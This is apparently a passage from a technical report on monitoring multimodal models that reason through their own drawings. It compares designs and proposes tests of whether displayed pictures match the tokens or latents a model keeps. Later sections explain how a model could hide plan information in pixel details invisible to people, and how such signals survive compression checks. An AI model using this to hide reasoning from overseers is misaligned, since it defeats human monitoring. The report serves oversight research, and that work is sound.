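If later steps receive the drawing only through its pixels, they get no information about it that is not in the displayed picture. This is an inference from the architecture and the code, not an experimental result.

Let $c$ be the context before drawing, $x_T, \ldots, x_0$ the versions of the latent from pure noise to finished, and $I$ the picture file. After a pixel round trip, the software computes the new cache entries from $c$, $I$ and the encoder's random draw, which has nothing to do with how the drawing went. So

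$$P(\text{later text} \mid c, I, x_T, \ldots, x_0) = P(\text{later text} \mid c, I).$$

Once we know the context and the picture, knowing the whole history of the drawing would not help us predict the text. In Transfusion the same holds with $x_0$ in place of $I$:

$$P(\text{later text} \mid c, x_T, \ldots, x_0) = P(\text{later text} \mid c, x_0).$$

The latent may contain information that the picture does not. The decoder might draw two slightly different latents as the same 8-bit picture, and a model that keeps the latent could respond differently to each. An overseer of Transfusion therefore has to ask whether the displayed picture matches the stored latent. A pixel round trip gives a stronger guarantee, because the stored state is derived from the displayed picture. CLEAR, a later system, removes the round trip and so lacks that guarantee.

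Both equations limit what the model can report about itself. Suppose the route switches corridors halfway through denoising, and someone then asks the model whether it considered another route. Nothing in its context records the switch, so if it writes "I first tried the left corridor", it can't be remembering the drawing. It may be repeating its opening text, guessing from the finished picture, or making the answer up.

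The guarantee has two limits. First, a picture can contain information that a person can't see. A colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains over 3 million 8-bit values, and changing some of them by a single level is invisible to a person but changes the encoder's input. The encoder's added noise might mask these changes in the latent tokens, but the vision encoder gets the pixels without that noise. Second, the guarantee applies only to the exact file that the software encoded. If a chat window shows a compressed copy or a thumbnail, the person sees a different picture from the one the model received.

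It also covers only the drawing step. The opening text usually stays in the context, and when the software feeds the picture back, the new image positions can attend to that text. The cache entries for a picture can therefore contain information that isn't in the picture, as with Chameleon's end-of-image marker.

### Replaying a denoised picture

Chameleon's token list is enough to recompute both the drawing and the text after it. With denoising, these become two separate jobs.

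Recomputing the text that follows the picture requires the weights, the earlier context and the finished image. For Transfusion, this means saving the image's exact latent, and for BAGEL's released code, it means saving the picture file without lossy compression. If latent tokens go back into the context, the operator must also save either the encoder's random draw or the re-encoded latent. The latent is small enough to store easily, since that of a large BAGEL picture has 262,144 numbers, about a megabyte at 32-bit precision.

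Recomputing the drawing also requires the initial noise, which can't be determined from the finished picture. BAGEL's sampler adds no randomness after the start, so the initial noise, the number of steps and the other settings determine the whole run. Some diffusion samplers add fresh noise at every step, so the operator also has to save that noise or the random seed used to generate it. An operator who logs only pictures and text can check everything the model did after drawing, but not whether the line took another route during denoising.

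The settings matter more than one might expect, because BAGEL's script does not simply follow the model's prediction. It uses classifier-free guidance, a common technique that makes images follow their prompts more closely. During the noisier part of the run, the transformer makes up to three predictions at each step. One uses the full context, one leaves out the latest prompt and the plan, and one leaves out the input image and the plan. If $v$ is the prediction with the full context and $v_{\varnothing}$ the one without the prompt and plan, the script first computes

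$$\tilde{v} = v_{\varnothing} + s\,(v - v_{\varnothing}),$$

with $s = 3$ by default. This triples the difference that the text makes. The script then does the same for the input image with a factor of 1.5, and scales the result down if it has become too large.

Guidance can make a picture agree with the written plan more strongly than the model's own prediction did, which matters to an overseer checking whether the picture follows the reasoning before it. If the plan only slightly shifts the model's prediction toward the right corridor, guidance can turn that shift into a firm red line. A replay with $s = 1$ and the same starting noise would show what the model draws without the exaggeration, although the picture might also look worse.

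### What remains after the drawing

What later text can use, and what a log must contain, depends on the design:

| Design | Later steps can attend to | Activations from the drawing | Enough to replay what follows | Also needed to replay the drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, Anole | The emitted tokens | Kept | Token list | Nothing |
| Transfusion | The finished latent | Discarded | Finished latent | Noise and sampler settings |
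| BAGEL, if it keeps the sampler's latent | That latent and vision-encoder features | Discarded | Finished latent and picture file | Noise and sampler settings |
| BAGEL's released code, picture handed back to draw again | A re-encoded latent and vision-encoder features | Discarded | Picture file and the encoder's random draw | Noise and sampler settings |
| BAGEL's released code, picture handed back to get text | Vision-encoder features | Discarded | Picture file | Noise and sampler settings |

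The table can be filled in from how the systems work, without an experiment. Only the activations column is counterintuitive, because denoising inside the transformer carries less forward from the act of drawing than discrete tokens do. When Chameleon draws the upper rows of a maze, anything it computes about the lower rows stays in the cache, where later text can use it. BAGEL discards the equivalent work at each of its 49 steps. With a pixel round trip, everything carried forward has to be in an image file that a person can open.

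Less can pass from the drawing to the answer without an overseer seeing it, but the overseer also loses more of the computation behind the picture unless someone saved the noise.

The picture and the answer can agree without either one influencing the other, because the same model produces both. Ge and colleagues measured this with a fine-tuned BAGEL and scrambled images. On each puzzle, the model tried to restore the image in one run and to write the correct order of the pieces in another, so the text could not have used the picture. The text was right 88.2% of the time when the picture was right and 64.3% of the time when it was wrong. In a second task, ordering views of an image by zoom level, the corresponding figures were 90.9% and 86.7%.

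Some of that gap probably reflects difficulty, since an easy puzzle is easy in either form. But the model also uses shared weights for the two skills. Ge and colleagues trained the model on 100,000 examples of restoring the zoom order as an image, then on 1,000 examples of writing it as text. It then wrote the order about as well as a model trained on 10,000 text examples alone. When they froze the shared weights during the drawing stage, the gains were weaker or less stable. So learning to draw solutions can improve a model's ability to write them, even when it has no drawing as input.

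## When a separate decoder draws the picture for the viewer

In BAGEL's released code, later steps receive a drawing only through its pixels, so the viewer and the model start from the same picture. In other designs, the model continues from an internal representation, and a separate decoder turns that representation into pixels for the viewer, which the reasoning model never receives.

Chameleon's decoder is also on a side branch, but its codes come from an autoencoder that learned to reproduce pixels. Many newer systems instead use a large diffusion model as the decoder, which can draw a convincing picture from very little information.

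### Steering an external diffusion model

Pan, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer between Modalities with MetaQueries*, connected a language model that can read images to an existing diffusion model, without changing the language model's weights. Suppose a user asks for the flag of the country that contains Yellowstone National Park:

1. The software appends a fixed number of learned vectors, called queries, to the prompt.
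2. The language model processes the queries, which can attend to everything in the prompt.
3. A connector, itself a transformer, converts the language model's outputs at the query positions into conditioning vectors.
4. The diffusion model starts from noise and draws a picture, guided by these vectors in place of its usual text prompt.

The system draws the American flag, although the prompt never names the country. A picture made this way can therefore reveal an inference that the model didn't write down.

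The visual quality of a picture is a poor guide to how much information reached the diffusion model. When Pan and colleagues replaced learned queries with random ones, the pictures still looked realistic, with FID worsening only from 7.43 to 8.59. But the score on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colours and positions, fell from 0.56 to 0.35. Visual quality levelled off at about 64 learned queries, while agreement with the prompt kept improving as more were added.

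The finished picture doesn't enter the context unless the software passes it back through the language model's vision encoder. The query positions could stay in the key-value cache, but the language model was trained before the queries were added, so it never learned to use them. A developer who wanted interleaved reasoning could pass the picture back this way or let the text continue without it. In the second case, a drawn maze route and the moves listed after it would both come from the same language model, but the moves wouldn't be based on the drawing.

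*BLIP3-o* (2025) describes a related design that generates the picture's CLIP embedding by flow matching. Like SigLIP's features, CLIP embeddings capture what a picture shows better than they capture its exact pixels. In a comparison, training with CLIP embeddings and a flow-matching loss was faster and gave better pictures than training with autoencoder latents. People can't view an embedding directly, so another decoder has to turn it into pixels. The BLIP3-o team listed step-by-step visual reasoning as work in progress.

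### Why the decoder has to invent detail

Other systems generate discrete image tokens, as Chameleon does, but their tokens describe what a picture shows. In *X-Omni* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the tokenizer takes features from the vision encoder SigLIP 2 and rounds each one to one of 16,384 codes. It was trained to answer questions about images, not to reproduce them. A 7-billion-parameter transformer predicts the codes, and an adapted version of FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image diffusion model, draws the pixels. X-Omni uses the same codes for reading and drawing, so it can read its own drawing without encoding the pixels again.

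A tokenizer trained to answer questions can discard any detail that doesn't affect the answers. Many different images then produce the same codes, and the decoder has to settle on one of them. It fills in the rest using patterns from its training images and the random noise it starts from. If $z$ is the list of codes, $\eta$ the starting noise and $R$ the renderer, the displayed picture is

$$I = R(z, \eta).$$

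Later text depends on the codes and on the earlier context $c$, but not on $I$:

$$P(\text{later text} \mid c, z, I) = P(\text{later text} \mid c, z).$$

Someone who has the context and the codes learns nothing more about the later text from the displayed picture, which is the opposite of what a pixel round trip guarantees. A different $\eta$ could bend the red line without changing the answer.

X-Omni's training gives some reason to expect the picture and the codes to agree. The decoder learned from codes of real images, but the transformer can produce combinations that no real image would give. Geng and colleagues reduced this mismatch with reinforcement learning. The transformer generated several lists of codes for a prompt, the fixed decoder drew a picture from each, and scoring models rated the pictures for appearance, agreement with the prompt and legible text. Training then made the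 better-rated lists more likely. This favours codes that the decoder turns into the requested picture, but none of the ratings depended on how X-Omni itself would interpret those codes.

Much of a picture's polish can come from the decoder, as Apple's Manzano shows. In *MANZANO*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) enlarged only the diffusion decoder and kept the language model at 3 billion parameters. When human raters judged pictures for 800 prompts, the score for structural integrity rose by 9.9, but the score for following instructions didn't change. A clean, unbroken line through a maze may therefore come more from a good decoder than from a definite plan.

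For image editing, Li, Qian and colleagues also give the decoder the original image, because the language model can't control individual pixels precisely. If such a system drew a route over a maze, the decoder could take the walls directly from that image. The viewer would then see the route among correct walls, even if the model's tokens had a wall in the wrong place.

Manzano writes images as discrete tokens but reads them through continuous features, so its decoder may not be a separate renderer in the strict sense. When the researchers made a 1-billion-parameter version use discrete tokens for reading as well as writing, its score on documents, charts and other text-heavy images fell from 73.3 to 62.3. To read its own drawing as it was trained to read images, Manzano would have to encode the decoded pixels, much as Janus-Pro does. The displayed picture, including any detail the decoder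 had made up, would then affect later text.

### LatentUM reasons without pixels

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LatentUM*, built a model specifically to reason over its own drawings without turning them into pixels. They started with InternVL3.5-4B, a vision-language model, which means that it reads images and writes text. To get discrete tokens, they trained a quantizer $Q$ that rounds the vision encoder's features $V$ while changing the model's answers as little as possible. For a question $X$ with answer $Y$, the main loss at the $j$-th token of the answer is

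$$\mathcal{L}_j = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(Y_j \mid Y_{<j}, X, V)\;\big\|\;p(Y_j \mid Y_{<j}, X, Q(V))\,\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the model's predictions change when it receives the rounded features instead of the originals. Losing a visual detail that never affects an answer does not increase this divergence.

The model keeps most of its ability to read images after the rounding. Its score fell from 54.6 to 52.3 on MMMU, a college-level benchmark, and from 88.9 to 85.5 on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't there.

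LatentUM represents a 448-by-448-pixel picture as 256 tokens, each made of eight codes from codebooks with 2,048 entries. That comes to 2,816 bytes, more than the 1,664 bytes Chameleon uses for a slightly larger picture. LatentUM therefore compresses less, but its codes preserve the information needed to answer questions about a picture, whereas Chameleon's preserve its appearance. In one reconstruction by Jin and colleagues, codes trained on pixels kept the style of the arrows on a sign but garbled its text, while LatentUM's codes kept the text and lost the arrow style. If a drawn plan contained a dashed arrow, a viewer might take it to mean a tentative move when the dashes came only from the renderer.

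LatentUM has one set of weights for drawing and another for reading, with shared attention. When it finishes a picture, it runs the picture's tokens through the reading weights and caches the result for use in generating later text. An overseer who saved the token list, the weights and the rest of the context could therefore replay what the model does next, as with Chameleon.

The renderer is an adapted version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that the researchers trained separately on 32 million images. It draws a picture from the rounded features in 25 denoising steps. Solving a maze doesn't require the renderer, so there is no picture to display unless someone runs it.

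In longer sequences, such as predicted views from a robot's camera, the renderer got the content right but changed the scene's appearance from one frame to the next. Jin and colleagues fixed much of this by also giving the renderer the first frame, which didn't change the tokens that the model predicted. So when a house looks the same in ten frames, a viewer can't conclude that the model kept track of its appearance.

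#### Mazes and robot navigation

The main evidence that skipping pixels helps comes from the Visual Spatial Planning benchmark, which uses mazes from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6. LatentUM and ThinkMorph were trained on the same 6,000 examples in ThinkMorph's usual format, with one drawn route per maze. LatentUM averaged 0.85 and ThinkMorph 0.76.

Jin and colleagues then tried a format with a new picture after every move. After training on the same examples, LatentUM scored 0.99 and ThinkMorph scored 0.71. ThinkMorph's pictures became noisier as the steps went on, which Jin and colleagues attribute to repeated decoding and encoding. This is plausible, because the small changes from each round trip can add up.

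Neither comparison isolates the effect of the pixels. The two systems differ in base model and image representation, and the results have no error bars. Gu and colleagues had also reported 86.67% for ThinkMorph on their navigation benchmark, higher than either score in the first comparison, so the size of the gap may depend on the mazes and the scoring.

The navigation experiment tests the route more cleanly because it uses the same model both ways. LatentUM predicts a robot's next camera view from four earlier frames and an action. At every step, the software can either feed the predicted tokens directly back as context for the next prediction or render them as a picture and encode it again. Going through pixels lowered the trajectory error from 1.40 to 1.34 and the relative pose error from 0.37 to 0.34.

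Jin and colleagues used the pixel route because this benchmark is sensitive to fine visual structure. The improvement is small and could be noise, but it counts against the idea that pixels only hurt performance. They did not report the same switch on mazes, which would have tested their explanation for the gap with ThinkMorph.

#### Do LatentUM and its viewers see the same thing?

For simple content, there is good evidence that the model's reading of its tokens partly agrees with the displayed picture. Jin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve LatentUM's drawings. For the prompt "five black teddy bears", the model answered questions from its own tokens about whether there were teddy bears, how many there were and what colour they were. The reward was the product of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers, and no pixels were involved. Yet the rendered pictures also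 improved. Their score on GenEval2, which uses another multimodal model to judge pictures, rose from 21.4 to 31.3. Tokens that LatentUM reads as five black bears are thus more likely to produce a picture that another viewer would read the same way. This test doesn't cover harder questions, such as whether a thin line clears the corner of a wall.

A drawing that is clear to a person can also be unclear to the model. Switching 6-by-6 mazes to greyscale cut LatentUM's success rate from 0.97 to 0.12, although 91% of its moves still brought it closer to the goal. The model often reached the goal without recognising it, while a person could recognise the goal by its shape and would expect the model to stop there.

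### CLEAR removes BAGEL's round trip

CLEAR started as BAGEL, so it shows what happens when developers remove the round trip from an existing model. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, wanted the model to answer questions about photographs damaged by blur, noise, compression or poor light. Given a blurred sign, for example, the model proceeds as follows:

1. It describes the damage in text and decides whether it can still answer.
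2. If it can't, it emits a marker that starts 30 denoising steps, which produce the latent of a restored picture.
3. The software puts this latent directly into the context, next to the vision encoder's features of the damaged photograph.
4. The model writes about what it can now make out, and answers.

The decoder can still turn CLEAR's latent into a picture for the viewer, but the model continues without it. Unlike LatentUM's renderer, this is BAGEL's ordinary autoencoder decoder, which is trained to reproduce images and needs no starting noise, so CLEAR's displayed picture should be closer to its stored state than LatentUM's is to its own.

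#### Training on answers

BAGEL first had to learn to answer questions from latents, so Hao and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 24,000 examples, roughly half of which included a restoration. In this stage, the model received both the generated latent and re-encoded features of the restored picture. One loss pulled the generated latent towards the clean photograph's latent, and another pulled the model's internal representation of the generated latent towards its representation of the clean photograph's features.

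The second stage used reinforcement learning and dropped the re-encoded features. The model made four attempts at each question, and GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers. Training then reinforced both the text and the denoising steps from the better attempts. Correct answers made up 75% of the reward, the decision whether to restore 15%, and proper formatting 10%. The reward did not include whether a person would find the picture accurate or clear.

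The researchers tested the variants on six benchmarks, using clean images and versions with 16 kinds of severe damage:

| Version | Clean images | Severely damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 66.86 | 59.57 |
| Fine-tuned | 69.34 | 63.04 |
| Fine-tuned, direct route, no reinforcement learning | 69.51 | 63.11 |
| Fine-tuned, round trip, reinforcement learning | 70.14 | 63.72 |
| Fine-tuned, direct route, reinforcement learning | 70.27 | 64.96 |

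When both were trained with reinforcement learning, the direct route beat the round trip by 1.24 points on damaged images and by only 0.13 on clean ones. Without reinforcement learning, the direct route added almost nothing to fine-tuning. When Hao and colleagues kept the direct route but stopped applying reinforcement learning to the denoising steps, the score on damaged images was 63.52, slightly below the round trip's. So the direct route helps when training can change what the model draws according to whether the answer was right, not simply because the latent is a better input than pixels. The paper gives one score per version and no error bars, so a difference of about one point needs some caution.

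#### Swapping the latent

To check whether the model used the restored latent, Hao and colleagues replaced it with the latent of the damaged photograph, keeping the number and positions of the tokens the same. The score on severely damaged images fell from 64.96 to 62.06.

The model restored only 36.4% of these images on average, and the swap can affect only those. If they account for the entire drop, the score on them fell by about 8 points, which is a large effect. Some of the drop may have come from the mismatch, since the model had been trained with a restored latent after the marker and received a damaged one. The final score was below that of the fine-tuned version without reinforcement learning.

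Still, this is direct evidence that CLEAR's answers depend on the stored latent. It doesn't show that they depend on the displayed picture, which could be replaced with a different one without changing the answer.

#### Does a sharper picture say more about the answer?

After reinforcement learning, CLEAR's pictures scored better on three measures of visual quality. BRISQUE fell from 43.73 to 41.53 and NIQE from 5.32 to 4.93 (lower is better for both), while MUSIQ rose from 42.63 to 45.74 (higher is better). Hao and colleagues conclude that rewarding correct answers and improving visual quality are "naturally aligned" because sharp edges and clear textures help the model read text and identify objects.

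Training gave no reward for the picture, so the latent could have become a code that the model could use but that decoded to noise. The scores indicate that this did not happen over this amount of training.

But all three measures work without the original photograph, so they can't show whether the restored details are correct. If a blurred sign says "EXIT" and the model draws a crisp "EDIT", the picture can still score well. The improvement may also come partly from removing the earlier training target. Training a latent to match the clean version tends to average over the possible details, which makes pictures smooth. And each version was scored only on the images it restored, so part of the difference could come from the two versions restoring different images.

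Hao and colleagues describe a failure in which the model was asked for the brand of a laptop in a heavily compressed photograph. The restored picture was clearer overall, but the logo remained unreadable. The model wrote that the laptop could be Dell or HP and guessed Dell, but the correct answer was HP. A viewer couldn't have told from the clearer picture which brand the model would choose, though in this case the model did state its uncertainty in the text.

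The stronger reading of "aligned" would need evidence that people who see only the displayed picture and the question can predict CLEAR's answer, including when it is wrong. The researchers would also need to compare the restored details with the clean photographs, which they have. For LatentUM, an overseer could draw the picture several times from the same tokens, with a different random start each time, to see which details stay the same.

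### Why developers might stop using the picture

CLEAR gives developers a reason to drop the round trip, the step that makes later text depend on the displayed picture. It got its best result by feeding a latent straight back into the context and using training to shape that latent to produce correct answers.

Speed is another reason. For the step-by-step mazes, Jin and colleagues report that ThinkMorph's sequences were four to five times longer than LatentUM's, so each training step took several times more compute. A system with a round trip also has to decode every picture before it can continue, whereas LatentUM can skip rendering. An operator who wants to show or store LatentUM's pictures has to run extra denoising solely for oversight.

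The accuracy gains from skipping pixels are less certain. CLEAR's 1.24-point gain is on severely damaged images and nearly disappears on clean ones. In LatentUM's navigation test, going through pixels worked slightly better. Developers working on other tasks may find that going through pixels barely lowers accuracy or even improves it.

A developer may also be able to keep the round trip and still train the drawing on the final answer. Hao and colleagues say that the frozen decoder and encoder block the training signal, but freezing alone doesn't block it, because gradients can pass through fixed weights. Rounding the picture to 8-bit values does block gradients, but a developer could skip the rounding during training or use an approximate gradient for it. This would take more memory and computation than the direct route, and CLEAR's experiments don't include such a version. Testing one would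 show how much of the 1.24 points comes from removing the pixels and how much from training the drawing on the answer.

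## Checking the picture against the state the model keeps

The most direct of the four questions to test is whether the displayed picture matches the stored image state, because anyone with access to the model can convert one into the other and look for differences. When a drawing affects later text only through its pixels, as in BAGEL's released code, the overseer only has to confirm that the software encoded the same file the viewer saw. When the model keeps tokens or latents, the overseer has to test whether they match the picture.

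### Sending discrete tokens around the loop

A model like Chameleon continues from the tokens it emitted and never encodes its own picture. The test adds that missing step:

1. Save the image tokens $s$ and everything before them.
2. Decode the tokens into the displayed picture, then encode that picture with the model's own tokenizer. This gives a second list, $s'$.
3. Count the share of the $T$ positions at which the lists agree.
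4. Generate 100 continuations from $s$ and 100 from $s'$, recomputing the key-value cache for $s'$ (end-of-image marker included), and compare the answers.

The share in step 3 is the token match:

$$\mathrm{TM}(s, s') = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[s_i = s'_i].$$

Researchers who watermark generated images have measured it, because a watermark in the tokens is useless if the tokens don't survive. Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, generated 1,000 pictures with Taming, a transformer that draws small photographs of a requested category as 256 tokens each. They decoded and re-encoded every picture, in some runs altering it in between:

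| Change before re-encoding | Tokens that match |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| JPEG compression, quality 25 | 31% |
| Blur | 26% |
| Added noise | 17% |
| Doubled brightness | 11% |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 2% |
| Mirror image | 1% |

So about 87 of the 256 tokens changed even when nobody touched the picture. For text that Llama 3.1 wrote, the match was 99.5%. (Text can fail too. A model may write "consistent" as "cons" and "istent", and the tokenizer will read it back as a single token.)

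Jovanović and colleagues give two reasons for the low rate. Developers train image tokenizers to turn pixels into codes and back into similar pixels, but not to recover the original codes from a decoded picture. The encoder is also sensitive to small shifts and edits that don't change the content.

They ran the same experiments on Chameleon and on RAR-XL, another image generator, and reached similar conclusions. Their detector still recognised the watermark from Chameleon's re-encoded tokens in 98% of unaltered pictures, with the false alarm rate set at 1%. Many of Chameleon's tokens must therefore stay the same after re-encoding. A second paper, *A Watermark for Auto-Regressive Image Generation Models* (2025), reports the same problem under the name "retokenization mismatch".

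These experiments used pictures of animals, objects and everyday scenes. Mazes have flat areas and thin lines, so the match rate for them could be higher or lower. An overseer should therefore measure it on the model's own drawings.

The table also shows that when the brightness of a photograph is doubled, only 11% of the tokens match, even though every object stays where it was. A low match rate alone therefore doesn't mean that the model and the viewer have different pictures.

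### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two models each draw a route through a maze as 1,024 tokens and then list the moves. For each model, the overseer counts how many of 100 continuations give the route that the displayed line shows:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that match after re-encoding | 614 (60%) | 1,004 (98%) |
| Original tokens, first 100 continuations | 90 | 90 |
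| Original tokens, another 100 | 88 | 91 |
| Re-encoded tokens, 100 continuations | 89 | 35 |

The second batch from the original tokens shows how much the count varies by chance. If the true rate is 90%, the counts from two batches typically differ by about 4.

The round trip changed 410 of model A's tokens, but its answers stayed the same. This is probably because the new codes draw nearly the same patches and the model treats them as equivalent. If so, the picture contains the information needed for the answer, despite the poor match rate. But model A would also give this result if it ignored its drawing and solved the maze from the original image. The round trip can't distinguish these explanations because it never shows the model a different route.

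Model B lost only 20 tokens, and most of its answers changed. The overseer should now decode $s'$ and compare the new picture with the old one. If a line that used to clear a wall now touches it, the tokenizer damaged a visible detail, and the original picture may have been a fair record of the state. If the two pictures look identical to a person, the answer relied on a difference between codes that the picture doesn't show.

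That second result would be more worrying, although it doesn't prove that model B stored a hidden plan. Li, Wu and colleagues found that codes that look similar often have distant embeddings, so a harmless-looking swap might confuse the model. Since only 20 tokens changed, the overseer can restore the original tokens one at a time and see which bring the old answer back. If those tokens all cover one corner of the route, the cause is probably a visual detail, but if they are scattered over blank background, the result is harder to explain innocently.

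### Measuring the distance between latents

Transfusion and CLEAR keep continuous latents, so there are no codes to count. The overseer decodes the kept latent $z$, converts the result to an ordinary 8-bit picture, encodes it to get $z'$, and computes a relative distance:

$$d = \frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert}{\lVert z \rVert}.$$

This distance will almost never be zero, so the overseer needs baselines to compare it with. Encoding the same picture twice shows how much of $d$ is due to the encoder's random sampling. For a second baseline, the overseer encodes a maze drawn by an ordinary program, sends the latent around the same loop and records the distance. If $d$ is much larger for the model's drawings than for the program's, the sampler is producing latents that the encoder would not, and decoding them may discard information.

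A single average over tens of thousands of numbers can hide a change in one maze cell. Computing the distance separately at each position and laying the results over the picture helps reveal it. The test then continues as before, with 100 continuations from $z$ and 100 from $z'$.

CLEAR would be a good candidate for repeating Hao and colleagues' latent swap with a re-encoded copy of the restored picture. This would show whether the displayed picture contains everything that the answer used. The gap between CLEAR's direct and round-trip versions can't show this, because the two versions also differ in training.

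### Drawing the same state several times

If the model has a separate renderer, as LatentUM does, the overseer can keep the stored tokens fixed and render them with, say, 20 different noise seeds. Any detail that varies between the images was either missing from the tokens or stored in a form the renderer could not use.

Suppose that in all 20 drawings the route turns right at the third cell, while the line clears one corner in 11 and touches it in 9. It is reasonable to attribute the turn to the model. Whether the line clears the corner is close to a coin toss by the renderer, which a viewer could not tell from a single drawing. Twenty drawings are enough to reveal variation this frequent, but they can miss rare variations. Even if all 20 agree, a different version could still appear in up to about 14% of drawings, at 95% confidence.

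Agreement between the drawings is weaker evidence than variation. A renderer trained on many mazes may draw straight black walls whatever the tokens contain. It may also copy details from another input, as Manzano's decoder can when it edits an existing image. To check for this, the overseer can give the renderer the tokens of a different maze and keep its other inputs the same. Features that stay the same probably come from the renderer or those other inputs.

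The drawings can also vary because a weak renderer fails to use information that the tokens contain. The reasoning model can help check for this, since it reads the tokens directly. If it gives the same answer to "does the line touch the corner?" every time while the drawings differ on that point, the tokens may specify the answer. The overseer would then need a better renderer before concluding that the state is vague.

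### Information that people cannot see

Even after a pixel round trip, the model may be using details of the picture that people can't see. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) is the classic demonstration of a model hiding information in such details.

CycleGAN trains two networks together. In this case, network $F$ turned aerial photographs into street maps and network $G$ turned maps back into photographs. Training penalised the difference between a photograph $x$ and its reconstruction,

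$$\lVert G(F(x)) - x \rVert,$$

while two further networks pushed the outputs to look like real maps and real photographs. A map has no place for the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, so a good reconstruction should be impossible.

Yet the reconstructions were nearly perfect. One photograph showed black dots on a white roof. The generated map showed that roof as solid grey, but $G$ restored the dots in the right places. When Chu and colleagues amplified the map's contrast, they found a fine pattern in areas that had looked empty. The networks had learned to hide the photograph's details there because training rewarded accurate reconstruction and the map still had to look like a map.

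The researchers then measured how fragile the hidden signal was. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint for a person to notice, changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied gradually across the picture had little effect. The hidden information was therefore mostly in tiny differences between neighbouring pixels, while the visible map was in the larger shapes.

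$G$ received only the map, so this was already a pixel round trip, and it didn't prevent the hiding. Converting the picture to 8-bit values probably wouldn't either, because rounding moves each value by at most half a level, much less than the noise that ruined the reconstruction.

Mild blurring or recompression is a better test because it damages the fine differences but leaves a red line through a maze intact. The overseer feeds the model its original drawing in one set of runs and a lightly compressed copy in another. If the two pictures look the same to a person but the answers change, the model may be using details that person can't see.

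This test needs a control, because image encoders react to compression even when a picture contains no hidden signal. JPEG compression halved the token match in Taming, though at a much harsher setting than this test needs. The overseer should have a program draw the same maze and route, and compress that picture too. If compression makes the answers worse by the same amount for both pictures, the model is just bad at reading compressed pictures. If it makes them worse only for the picture the model drew, a hidden signal becomes a serious possibility.

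A picture can pass the test and still carry a hidden message. Jovanović and colleagues' watermark, for example, is invisible to people. A secret key marks a quarter of the image codes as "green", the sampler is slightly biased towards those codes, and a detector later counts them. The researchers fine-tuned Chameleon's decoder and a copy of its encoder on distorted pictures to make the watermark more robust. The detector then found the watermark in 89% of the pictures on average after blur, noise, compression or brightening. This watermark shows only that a picture is marked, but a model could use the same principle to encode part of a plan in the thickness of a line or the shade of a background, and light compression would leave both in place.

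A stricter check is to have a program list the cells that the red line crosses and redraw the maze from that list. The new picture would keep only the route from the original. This works for mazes, but few other pictures can be described so briefly.

The fine-tuning also makes the token match harder to interpret as a measure of oversight. It trained the decoder to draw pictures from which the encoder copy could recover the codes, which raised Taming's match rate from 66% to generally above 80%. A second training term kept the pictures close to the original decoder's. This training resembles CycleGAN's, and some of the recovered information may be in pixel differences that nobody can see. A developer could use the method to recover tokens from saved pictures, but the higher match rate wouldn't show that viewers see more of the stored state.

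None of the experiments on unified models described so far tests for such a hidden signal. CLEAR and LatentUM compared direct and pixel routes, which would not reveal a signal that survives in the pixels. ThinkMorph may have less of it because it was trained to imitate existing drawings. The risk is greater when training rewards correct answers and can also change the drawing, as in CLEAR's second stage, because a hidden signal that helps the model answer correctly would then be rewarded.

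### What closed products expose

Only the provider of a commercial model has the weights and the tokens or latents, so outsiders can't decode the stored state or continue generation from an altered copy of it. They must rely on the documentation and what the product returns.

#### Google

Google sells its image models under the name Nano Banana, which *Nano Banana image generation* describes as Gemini's "native image generation capabilities". "Native" doesn't identify a design, since the word could also describe Chameleon, Transfusion and BAGEL. The architecture entry in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) states only that the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to that model's card. The entry doesn't specify whether the model draws with discrete tokens or by denoising, or what the model keeps afterwards.

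Google has exposed interim images. According to Google documentation quoted by APIYI, a third-party vendor of access to the models, Gemini 3 image models generate interim images to test composition and logic, and the last image in the thinking process is also the final one. In APIYI's own tests, the drafts came back as ordinary images with no flag marking them as thoughts, and each counted as 1,120 tokens. Google Cloud lists "high" as the only thinking level for Gemini 3 Pro Image, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Image defaults to "minimal".

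A viewer of these drafts still can't tell how closely they match what Gemini kept. Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking* separates the two. Each thought step always has a signature, which is "an encrypted representation of the model's internal reasoning state", and may also have a summary of text, images or both. The guide presents the summary as insight into the reasoning, not as a complete copy.

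As an example of a thought without a summary, Google writes in the guide that "image latents may not have text summaries". This suggests that some Gemini thoughts contain image latents. The guide doesn't define these latents or explain whether later reasoning uses them, the decoded pictures or both.

Developers who manage the conversation themselves must send the thought blocks back unchanged, so they hold a copy of the state that they can't read. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* compares the signature to a "save state" and adds that Gemini 3 Pro Image doesn't return an error if a developer leaves it out. A developer could therefore run a crude version of the round-trip test by requesting the same edit many times, sending the earlier picture with its signature in half the requests and without the signature in the rest. If the two sets of results differ consistently, the signature contributed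 something that the picture and the visible text did not. The test wouldn't show whether that was a latent, hidden text or something else.

#### OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, a main model such as GPT-6 Astra draws by calling a GPT Image model as a tool in OpenAI's interface. The main model first rewrites the user's prompt, and developers can read the rewritten version. The GPT Image model then returns a picture file.

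According to OpenAI's guide, its image models before GPT Image 2 "generate images by first producing specialized image tokens", using 272 to 4,160 tokens for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture, depending on the quality setting. That passage doesn't specify whether a diffusion model then turns the tokens into pixels, as in X-Omni. For the current GPT Image 2.5 models, the sections on settings and costs list prices per output token but don't describe the architecture, and a billing unit is poor evidence of how a model generates images.

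Developers can also request partial images while a picture is being generated, at an extra charge of 100 tokens each. These are early views of one picture, whereas Gemini's drafts are separate attempts. OpenAI offers them to give users faster visual feedback, but that doesn't guarantee that they accurately show the model's internal state.

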